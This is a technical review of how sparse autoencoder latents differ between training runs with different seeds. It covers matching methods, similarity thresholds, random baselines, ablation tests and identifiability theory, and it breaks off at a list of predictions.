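# How sparse autoencoder latents vary between training runs, and what this does to concept coverage

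## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it means to cover a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into pieces that a person can name. For each internal state, the SAE activates a few of its many units and tries to rebuild the state from them. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set of latents from one training run is called a dictionary. Many papers call a latent a "feature", but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reserves that word for the concept that a latent may represent. The distinction is useful because a dictionary can contain latents that match no concept anyone has listed, and can lack latents for concepts that people have listed.

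People list the concepts in a dictionary because they want to use it to check models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported latents in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to security flaws in code, to deception and to dangerous content such as the making of bioweapons. Some researchers hoped to list everything a model represents, so that they could verify, for instance, that it will never lie. Such a check depends on which latents are missing as well as which are found, so if no latent for a concept turns up, someone has to decide what its absence means.

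### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. If the list has 768 numbers, it is a vector, or point, in a 768-dimensional space.

Most work with SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, where each weight measures how strongly the concept is present in the text. If "French" is a direction, French text has a large component along it, and adding the direction to the activations should push the model towards French. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts work this way, from a weaker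 one, in which only some do. The evidence they collect favours the weaker version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and steering along single directions changes behaviour, but some well-documented representations are not captured by any single direction.

A second assumption, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can fit at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the idea, demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and cautioned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones.

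*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, in which two concepts share one dimension. The concepts f₁ and f₂ are independent, each on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the pair is stored as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first concept and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0 and the input looks empty. If each concept is on 1% of the time, the decoder is wrong on one input in ten thousand and recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are. Three concepts can similarly share a plane, at angles of 120 degrees to one another. A decoder that discards negative values then recovers any concept exactly when it is on alone,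 but if all three are on with equal strength they cancel to zero.

So crowding does little harm as long as few concepts are active at the same time and the decoder has some nonlinearity. In both examples, however, the directions are known beforehand. In a trained language model, an SAE has to estimate them from activations alone. Shi and colleagues distinguish reading a concept's value from identifying its direction, since the values can be readable even when the data fit more than one set of directions.

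### The equations

Write x for the activation vector. The SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here z is the list of latent activations, one number per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix E is one latent's encoder vector, which determines when the latent fires. Each column of the matrix D is one latent's decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The vectors e and d are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The number of latents, called the width of the dictionary, is normally many times the number of dimensions of x; Paulo and Belrose used a ratio of 36.

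Training adjusts E, D, e and d so as to minimise, over a large body of text, a loss of the form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z) + α·A

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty on activity among the latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. The last term, which only some designs use, revives dead latents, meaning latents that have stopped firing altogether. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the main designs in this common form. They differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

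- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original design: σ replaces negative values by zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latent activations.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4: σ keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK: σ keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, which lets one input use more than k latents and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
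- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*: each latent has its own learned threshold, and the penalty applies to the number of active latents instead of their total strength.
- Matryoshka, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*: the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, made of the first m₁ latents, the first m₂ and so on, so that the early latents must do a passable job by themselves.

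The L1 penalty has two drawbacks. It pulls every activation towards zero, including those of latents that should fire strongly. The penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction or making the activations sparser, by halving all the latent activations and doubling the length of the decoder vectors. To prevent this, designers usually fix every decoder vector at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

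Sparse autoencoders have become very wide. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations. But width can overstate the number of working latents. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million that work. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents, mainly by using the extra loss term and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

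### What a seed fixes

An SAE starts from random numbers, and training improves them step by step. A computer generates these numbers from a single integer called a seed, and it produces the same numbers again unless the seed changes. Designers commonly derive the encoder's starting values from the decoder's, or the reverse, so one random draw can determine the starting values of both matrices.

Two runs can differ in more than their starting weights. They can process the same batches of text in a different order, so a latent that would have settled on one pattern early in training may settle on another. They can also train on different samples of data. One run may use the first 8 billion tokens of a corpus, while another uses a different stretch or a different corpus. Unlike a change of order, a change of sample alters how often each concept occurs in training and may leave some out.

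Papers differ on which of these a "seed" controls. Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Even so, in their largest comparison, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on a component of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Barez and colleagues list data order and randomness in the optimiser as further sources of instability. An experiment with fixed data therefore probably understates how much two dictionaries would differ if two teams each collected their own activations.

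Two dictionaries may also agree partly because they were trained from the same seed. Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Anyone who treats agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries, such as those for neighbouring layers, as a sign that the latents are real needs to rule out this explanation.

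These seeds affect only the SAE. The language model is already trained and its weights are frozen, so it produces the same activations for the same text in every SAE run. If two SAE runs on one model differ on a concept, the difference cannot come from the model. Whether separately trained language models represent the same concepts is a different question, which researchers call universality.

### Coverage

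Suppose someone draws up a list of concepts, say the chemical elements or the kinds of deception, and goes through a dictionary looking for each. The coverage of the list is a fraction:

coverage = (listed concepts for which some latent meets the criterion) ÷ (all listed concepts)

Measuring what fraction of a list of concepts an autoencoder covers requires a criterion for when a concept is present, and there are several reasonable ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a list of 26 concepts, one for each letter of the alphabet, of the form "this token starts with that letter". For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, and picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. They then measured how well the latent detected the letter using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that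 is high only if the latent fires on most of the right tokens and few wrong ones.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the best latent for "starts with S" has an F1 of 0.81, so S counts as covered if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.85. That one letter changes the dictionary's coverage of the alphabet by nearly four percentage points. Chanin and colleagues found that in dictionaries where few latents fire per token, the letter latents tend to be right when they fire but miss many cases, and that the pattern reverses where many fire. Counting only false alarms could therefore rank two dictionaries in the opposite order from counting only misses.

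Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering matters such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the lowest error. This gives a graded score, so deciding whether a concept is present requires choosing a cut-off. They also acknowledge that the method depends on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a model to have. Templeton and colleagues instead started from a latent and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate whether the texts on which it fired were about, for instance, the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent that fires on only half of all mentions of the bridge would pass that test, so the test can show that a latent matches its label but is a rather weak criterion for coverage.

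### Splitting, absorption and the missing concept

Even with a fixed criterion, the sparsity rule can remove a general concept from a dictionary in two main ways, though the dictionary still contains the information.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent, typically as the dictionary gets wider. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to interpret, but the general concept survives only as a shared component of their decoder vectors. Chanin and colleagues found a milder case in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, where one latent fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier that can use both latents detects the letter much better than one limited to a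 single latent. So whether the dictionary covers the letter depends on whether two latents can jointly count as covering a concept.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the dictionary mentioned above, the "starts with S" latent fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder vector contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. This latent overlaps with that direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the "short" latent, which sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of the word. After they removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

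Absorption lowers the loss. "Short" always begins with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active latents, while the absorbed version takes one for the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader concept stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the width or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is therefore a fault of the method, and we should not expect a second run with a new seed to fix it.

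Matryoshka training targets both problems by making its early latents reconstruct the input without help from later, more specialised ones. It reduces absorption but makes reconstruction slightly worse. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful latents.

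Suppose we check a dictionary against a list of chemical elements and find no latent for xenon. There are three possible explanations. The model may have no direction for xenon. SAEs of this width and sparsity may consistently lack a xenon latent, because xenon is too rare in the training text or because the SAE has split or absorbed it. Or the latent may have failed to form from this run's starting weights when it would have formed from others. A probe can help test the first explanation. Chanin and colleagues' probes identified first letters better than any single latent did, so the information was in the activations. A poor probe score is weaker evidence that the concept is missing, since Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout can do badly on a concept that a nonlinear one recovers almost perfectly. Distinguishing between the other two explanations requires further training runs.

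## How latents from two training runs are compared

Searching each additional dictionary from scratch for a xenon latent is slow, so researchers who study seed dependence usually compare the dictionaries directly, looking in one for a counterpart to each latent in the other.

### Why latents have to be matched

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 4,017 may fire on xenon in one dictionary but need not in another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE. Reordering the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way produces an SAE that computes the same function, though its weights look entirely different entry by entry. Any sensible comparison has to treat the two SAEs as identical.

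A decoder vector's length is arbitrary too, because the activations can make up for it, so researchers compare only directions, using the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most studies compute it between decoder vectors. Two dictionaries of n latents each give an n × n table of cosines, and there are two common ways to use this table to pair latents.

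One-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. Three latents can be paired in only six ways, but a real dictionary has far too many possible pairings to list. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without listing them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

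Nearest-neighbour matching is simpler. It matches each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second with the highest cosine similarity, even if that latent already has a match.

Here is a made-up case in which the two methods disagree. Dictionary A has latents A1, A2 and A3, dictionary B has B1, B2 and B3, and their decoder vectors have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
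| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A3 pairs with B3. With a match threshold of 0.7, all three latents of A have a match. The Hungarian algorithm can pair B1 with only one latent. Pairing it with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.95 = 2.05. Pairing it with A2 leaves A1 with B2, for a total of 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.35. The algorithm chooses the second option because its total is the highest of the six possible pairings. A1 then counts as unmatched because its cosine with B2 is only 0.60, although its cosine with B1 is 0.90. A table like this could arise if A had split a concept into two latents and B had not.

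Nearest-neighbour matching also gives different results depending on which run it starts from. When it starts from B, the closest latent to B2 is A1, at 0.60, so only two of B's three latents have a match.

For a coverage check, the nearest neighbour is the more natural choice, because the question is whether B has anything like A1, even if B1 also resembles other latents. One-to-one matching suits comparisons of whole dictionaries, since it cannot count one latent twice. In practice the choice has mattered little. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents was essentially the same under both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both.

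### The 0.7 threshold and the strict rule

Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is a convention and sounds lax, since two vectors with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart. Paulo and Belrose found some support for it in a pair of dictionaries trained on the language model Pythia 160M. The matched cosines fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs, which makes a cut between them less arbitrary than a cut through a smooth spread. In one of their published examples, with a cosine of 0.75, the automatically generated descriptions of both latents mention percentage signs. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one description is about abbreviations in legal citations and the other about punctuation marks. But they deliberately chose pairs below 0.7 in which one latent had a good description and the other a poor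 one, so the examples only illustrate the threshold.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the matching threshold for several SAE designs. Raising it always reduced the number of latents counted as recurring across runs, but the designs ranked in the same order. Comparisons between designs are therefore more reliable than any single percentage of recurring latents.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test than a single cosine similarity. They run the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder vectors and again on the encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and its cosine similarity with that partner is at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Comparing the two matchings is a useful check, since the average cosine similarity was 0.72 where they agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

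### The probability that a latent reappears

Comparing two runs gives a yes or no for each latent, which cannot distinguish a latent that nearly always forms from one that formed twice by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate a probability for each latent. They train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in their starting weights and choose one as the anchor. For each latent i in the anchor, they count the other runs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If this count is Xᵢ, then the estimated reappearance probability is

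p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ ÷ N

Because the other runs are independent of one another, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ. The standard error of the estimate is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ N). In their main experiment N is 95, so the standard error is at most about 0.05. They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in no more than 4.

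Few teams can afford 96 training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same threshold but compares latents with only two other runs in its main experiments and four in a check. It labels a latent stable if it matches in all of them and unstable if it matches in none. Labels based on so few runs are much noisier. A latent that reappears 75% of the time has a 56% chance of matching in both of two runs, and a 32% chance of matching in all of four. If a latent matches in none of 95 runs, its true probability of matching is very likely below about 3%, but after two failures it could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

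The average reappearance probability of the latents in a dictionary is the share of them we should expect to find in one more run. The reappearance probability therefore refines the pairwise share, and both depend on the threshold.

### Why 30% and 0.80 need not conflict

Song and colleagues propose a different kind of score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which has no threshold. For two dictionaries with decoder vectors a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, it is

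PW-MCC = (1/n) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings, so that b_π(i) is the partner of aᵢ. The Hungarian algorithm finds the maximum. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs. The absolute value makes a latent equivalent to its mirror image, which is standard in the mathematics of dictionary learning. It is slightly generous for SAEs whose activations are never negative, because there a flipped latent adds the opposite of what the original adds.

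Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and present it as evidence against Paulo and Belrose's pessimism. But the 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's best-known figure, the 30% overlap between two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, is the share of latents that pass a test.

The average cosine and the share of pairs that match constrain each other only loosely. If s is the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7, the average is below s + 0.7(1 − s) = 0.7 + 0.3s, because the matching pairs have cosines of at most 1 and the others have cosines below 0.7. An average of 0.80 therefore implies that more than a third of the pairs match, but the share could be as high as 100%, if every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.80. A share of 30% allows any average from 0.21 to just under 0.79.

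The 30% and 0.80 figures don't contradict each other, although by this arithmetic they could not quite describe the same decoder vectors. The 30% includes only latents whose encoder vectors also agree, which can exclude any number of pairs with close decoder vectors, and the two figures come from different models and dictionaries. A direct test would compute both on the same SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) comes close by reporting three measures: the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine is above 0.7, and the strict share that requires encoder and decoder to agree.

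### What random dictionaries would score

An average cosine has another complication, which is that unrelated dictionaries do not score zero. For random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between any two averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. But nearest-neighbour matching picks the best of n candidates, and the best of many small random numbers is noticeably above zero. On average it is at most

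√(2 ln n ÷ d)

With 768 dimensions and 16,384 latents, this bound is 0.16. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide raises it only to 0.19, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the width. Reducing the dimension to 128 instead raises it to 0.39. In very small artificial problems, chance can account for most of the similarity. With 16 latents in 8 dimensions, the size of one of Song and colleagues' tests, a random latent's nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of about 0.68, ignoring sign.

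Chance similarity affects averages much more than shares. In 768 dimensions, two random directions essentially never reach a cosine of 0.7, so chance adds almost nothing to the share of latents matched above that threshold. An average, however, includes the chance cosine of every latent that has no real counterpart. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, takes an average matched cosine of about 0.35 to mean that different seeds find different dictionaries. That is probably right, but judging how different they are requires knowing the dimension. In 128 dimensions, an average of 0.35 would be hard to tell from chance.

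Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives the baseline from the distribution of cosines between random unit vectors and reports scores as multiples of it. The derived baseline is within 0.03% of simulated values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128 dimensions, TopK dictionaries from different seeds eventually reached an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times random. The baseline is therefore about 0.30, and even identical dictionaries could score only 3.3 times random. On a layer of the language model Pythia-410M, the scores were 4.3 to 4.7 times random, but the baseline there is only about 0.1, so the larger multiple doesn't show that the dictionaries agree better.

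The random baseline is most informative early in training. In Liu's arithmetic model, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones, but their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar result for SAEs trained with limited computing power, whose decoder similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline while reconstruction appeared to have converged. (The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two count as one piece of evidence.) The paper also treats the scores for different pairs of runs as dependent, which affects the error bars, because five runs give ten pairs but not ten independent measurements. Long training narrows the gap,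 so the concern is mainly with SAEs whose training stopped as soon as the reconstruction looked good.

Liu also found that resampling dead latents, a common way to reactivate them, can inflate the agreement score. Resampling raised the score to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling.

As another baseline besides random directions, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable latents in these SAEs fell sharply, while SAEs on the trained GPT-2 still had a large group of stable latents. Automatic descriptions of the random model's latents could still score well, so agreement between runs detects a failure that readable descriptions would miss.

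### Whether matched latents do the same thing

All these measures compare vectors, but Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents also have the same effect on the model. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each and matched them to latents in the other four with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives 2,560 pairs per setting.

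Li then ablated each latent, which means subtracting its contribution from every vector at that layer and running the rest of the model. If δ is the resulting change in the model's output and δ′ is the change from ablating the partner instead, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images that Li had kept out of training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the two changes may differ by up to half the size of the first. A partner with the same effect at half the strength would only just pass.

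| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The controls suggest that pairs rarely pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had frozen random decoder vectors, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents.

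Every pair that passed had both its encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, so the usual threshold discards almost nothing useful. But many pairs above it failed: 41% in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. Li's formula for the error at the ablated layer itself helps to explain why. It is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ measures how well the two latents' activations agree across the image patches, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even if the activations agree perfectly and r takes its best value, the error cannot fall below 1 − c², which is 0.51 for a cosine of 0.7. Getting it down to 0.25 takes a cosine of at least 0.87. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, using a separate setting, the best decoder threshold was 0.96. The layer formula predicted the results better than the two cosines did, with 23 to 34 mistakes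 per 2,560 pairs against 57 to 86. Li introduced it after seeing the main results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a new sample of latents.

A latent with no good partner might still exist in the other dictionary as a combination of several latents, which could happen through splitting. Li tried to rebuild each latent's contribution from a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Among the pairs that scored below 0.7 on either cosine, this worked for at most 11 in any setting, so splitting explains few of the failed matches here.

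It is unclear how far the percentages carry over to language models. These SAEs are small and use an L1 penalty, and each set was trained on only 4,000 images. The worst setting also had 552 latents active on each patch, which is far from sparse, so the 12% may be due to this density as much as to random seeds. The percentages also depend on the chosen bound of 0.25. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the pass rate from 7.5% to 16.3% in the first setting and from 61% to 75% in the last.

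### What a match leaves open

Two latents with similar decoder vectors can fire on different inputs. Li tested this by copying SAEs, keeping the decoder vectors in place and swapping the encoder vectors around. Every latent then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its partner, but none of the 640 pairs passed the ablation test. Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the encoders also agree guards against this extreme case. However, neither the encoder cosine nor the decoder cosine includes the constant offset that also affects how easily a latent fires.

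A match also doesn't show that a latent means what its label says. Paulo and Belrose assume that two matched latents refer to the same concept, but allow that the concept may make no sense to a human. Li checked whether latents that pass the ablation test have the same name in both dictionaries, using photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. More than nine in ten latents matched no labelled object well enough to get a name. In the few pairs where both latents had names, the names nearly always agreed, whether or not the pair passed the ablation test, so the comparison was inconclusive. Song and colleagues note that two dictionaries can agree closely and still support explanations that misdescribe what the model does.

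A match between two latents is a good reason to check the one in the second dictionary, but it isn't enough to count the concept as covered there. If the first latent only just passes the coverage criterion, as the "starts with S" latent does at an F1 threshold of 0.8, a counterpart with a decoder cosine of 0.9 could fire on slightly fewer of the right words and fail. Checking this requires running the labelled examples through both SAEs.

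## Theory: when two runs must find the same dictionary

A second dictionary needs its own check only if it can differ from the first. Long before anyone trained SAEs on language models, researchers asked when data determines the sparse dictionary that produced it. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any method that reconstructs the data from a few active elements must recover the original dictionary. Under those conditions, changing the seed can change only the order and scaling of the decoder vectors.

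### The spark condition

No method can identify a dictionary's latents if two different sets of latent activations add up to the same vector, because the data then fit both equally well. The spark condition rules this out. Call a list of latent activations a code, and call it k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A decoder matrix D meets the condition at sparsity k if, for any two k-sparse codes z and z′,

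Dz = Dz′ only when z = z′

The spark of D is the smallest number of its decoder vectors that can be linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The condition that different k-sparse codes give different vectors holds exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. If a weighted sum like this has 2k or fewer terms, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

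Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have a spark of 3 because no two are parallel but all three add up to zero. They meet the condition at k = 1 and fail it at k = 2, since a₁ + a₂ = −a₃. The condition allows negative activations, so it is stricter than most SAEs need. It is easy to meet in high dimensions. Randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which is enough for any k up to 384.

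### How the data fix the dictionary

Different codes must give different vectors, but the data must also be varied enough to tell one dictionary from another. Song and colleagues adapt Hillar and Sommer's theorem as follows. For a given width and k, there is a "witness set" of

n = k × (width choose k)²

k-sparse codes, where "width choose k" is the number of ways to pick k latents from the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries of that width both meet the spark condition, and the second can rebuild, from k-sparse codes, every vector that the first produces from the witness set. Then the two dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their decoder vectors.

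A case with 16 latents and k = 3 shows where the formula comes from. There are 560 triples of latents. Each triple gets 1,680 codes, for 940,800 in all, chosen so that any three codes on the same triple are linearly independent. A second dictionary that rebuilds all the resulting vectors also has only 560 triples, so at least three of the 1,680 vectors from any one triple of the first dictionary must share a triple in the second. Those three vectors span a three-dimensional subspace, so both triples span that same subspace.

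Overlaps between subspaces then identify the individual latents. The subspaces spanned by latents {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} share only one line, the direction of latent 1. The corresponding subspaces in the second dictionary must share the same line, so the two triples there have exactly one latent in common, and it lies along that line. This step fails if latent 1 only ever occurs together with latent 2, because every overlap that contains latent 1 then also contains latent 2.

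The witness set grows extremely fast:

| Width | k | Codes in the witness set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 940,800 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 268 million |
| 16,384 | 2 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16,384 | 32 | about 2 × 10²⁰⁰ |
| 65,536 | 32 | about 8 × 10²³⁸ |

Song and colleagues trained their SAEs of width 16,384 on 500 million tokens, which would be enough only at k = 1. The SAEs could still agree at larger k, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the counting argument allows for the worst case. In an artificial test with 16 planted features and k = 3, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs came close to the planted dictionary with 50,000 vectors, about a nineteenth of the number in the table. Nobody can check whether real activations contain a witness set, because that depends on the true codes, which can't be observed. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations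 as empirical evidence, without claiming that the theorem guarantees it.

### What real SAEs violate

To apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues require exact sparsity, near-zero reconstruction error on data that include the witness set, and that decoding a code and encoding the result returns the same code. The TopK rule provides the sparsity. The last requirement implies the spark condition, because an encoder maps each input to one code and so cannot return two different codes that decode to the same vector. The argument does not cover SAEs with an L1 penalty, since their number of active latents varies from input to input.

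The round trip cannot be exact in a normal SAE. The encoder can recover latent i correctly, whichever other latents are active, only if latent i's encoder vector is perpendicular to every other latent's decoder vector. In 768 dimensions at most 768 latents can satisfy this, and SAEs usually have many more. The difference between the encoder's quick estimate and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap. The spark condition still holds if, for every k-sparse code, the encoder's error is less than about 70% of the code's length.

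Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for instance, may leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Two dictionaries with equal errors can miss different parts of the activations, and the theorem does not apply to either.

An SAE's width can also make runs differ. If the model represents more concepts than the SAE has latents, the SAE may be unable to reach zero error, and each run can learn a different subset of the concepts. If the SAE has spare latents, several can represent one concept, and different runs can divide that concept differently. Two latents that point the same way reduce the spark to 2, which violates the condition even at k = 1.

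The theorem also doesn't cover training. It compares dictionaries that already fit the data, but training can stop at a local solution, where no small change lowers the loss even though a very different dictionary would fit better. Runs with different seeds can stop at different local solutions even if the best dictionary is unique. Liu found that agreement between runs kept rising long after the reconstruction error had levelled off, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from ending training too early.

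### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, address two of these problems, narrow dictionaries and imperfect fits. They assume that a model builds each representation as a non-negative weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. They call these atomic directions, and the weights atomic activations. They also need a stronger version of the spark condition, in which the distance between two vectors is at least a fixed fraction of the distance between their codes.

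If every combination of K atoms occurs, with varied enough strengths, the atomic dictionary is the most economical exact description. No dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active directions, and a dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions on some input. Earlier uniqueness results compared only dictionaries with the same width and sparsity.

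Their "recovery principle" covers an SAE with m latents, fewer than the number of atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The SAE recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some decoder vector points almost exactly along the atom and its latent fires on almost the same inputs. Two runs must therefore share the atoms that are common enough to pass this test, whatever their seeds, but can differ on the rest. A rare concept such as xenon would have no guarantee.

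The principle requires that no atom always occurs with another, that the SAE uses the right sparsity, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The last assumption allows local solutions that are nearly as good as the best one.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of atoms an SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α). At α = 2, the guarantee covers at most 128 atoms for an SAE with 16,384 latents, since C exceeds 1. Word frequencies in natural language are closer to α = 1. At α = 1.05, making the dictionary a hundred times wider raises the guaranteed number by only about a quarter. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the proof guarantees.

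Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:
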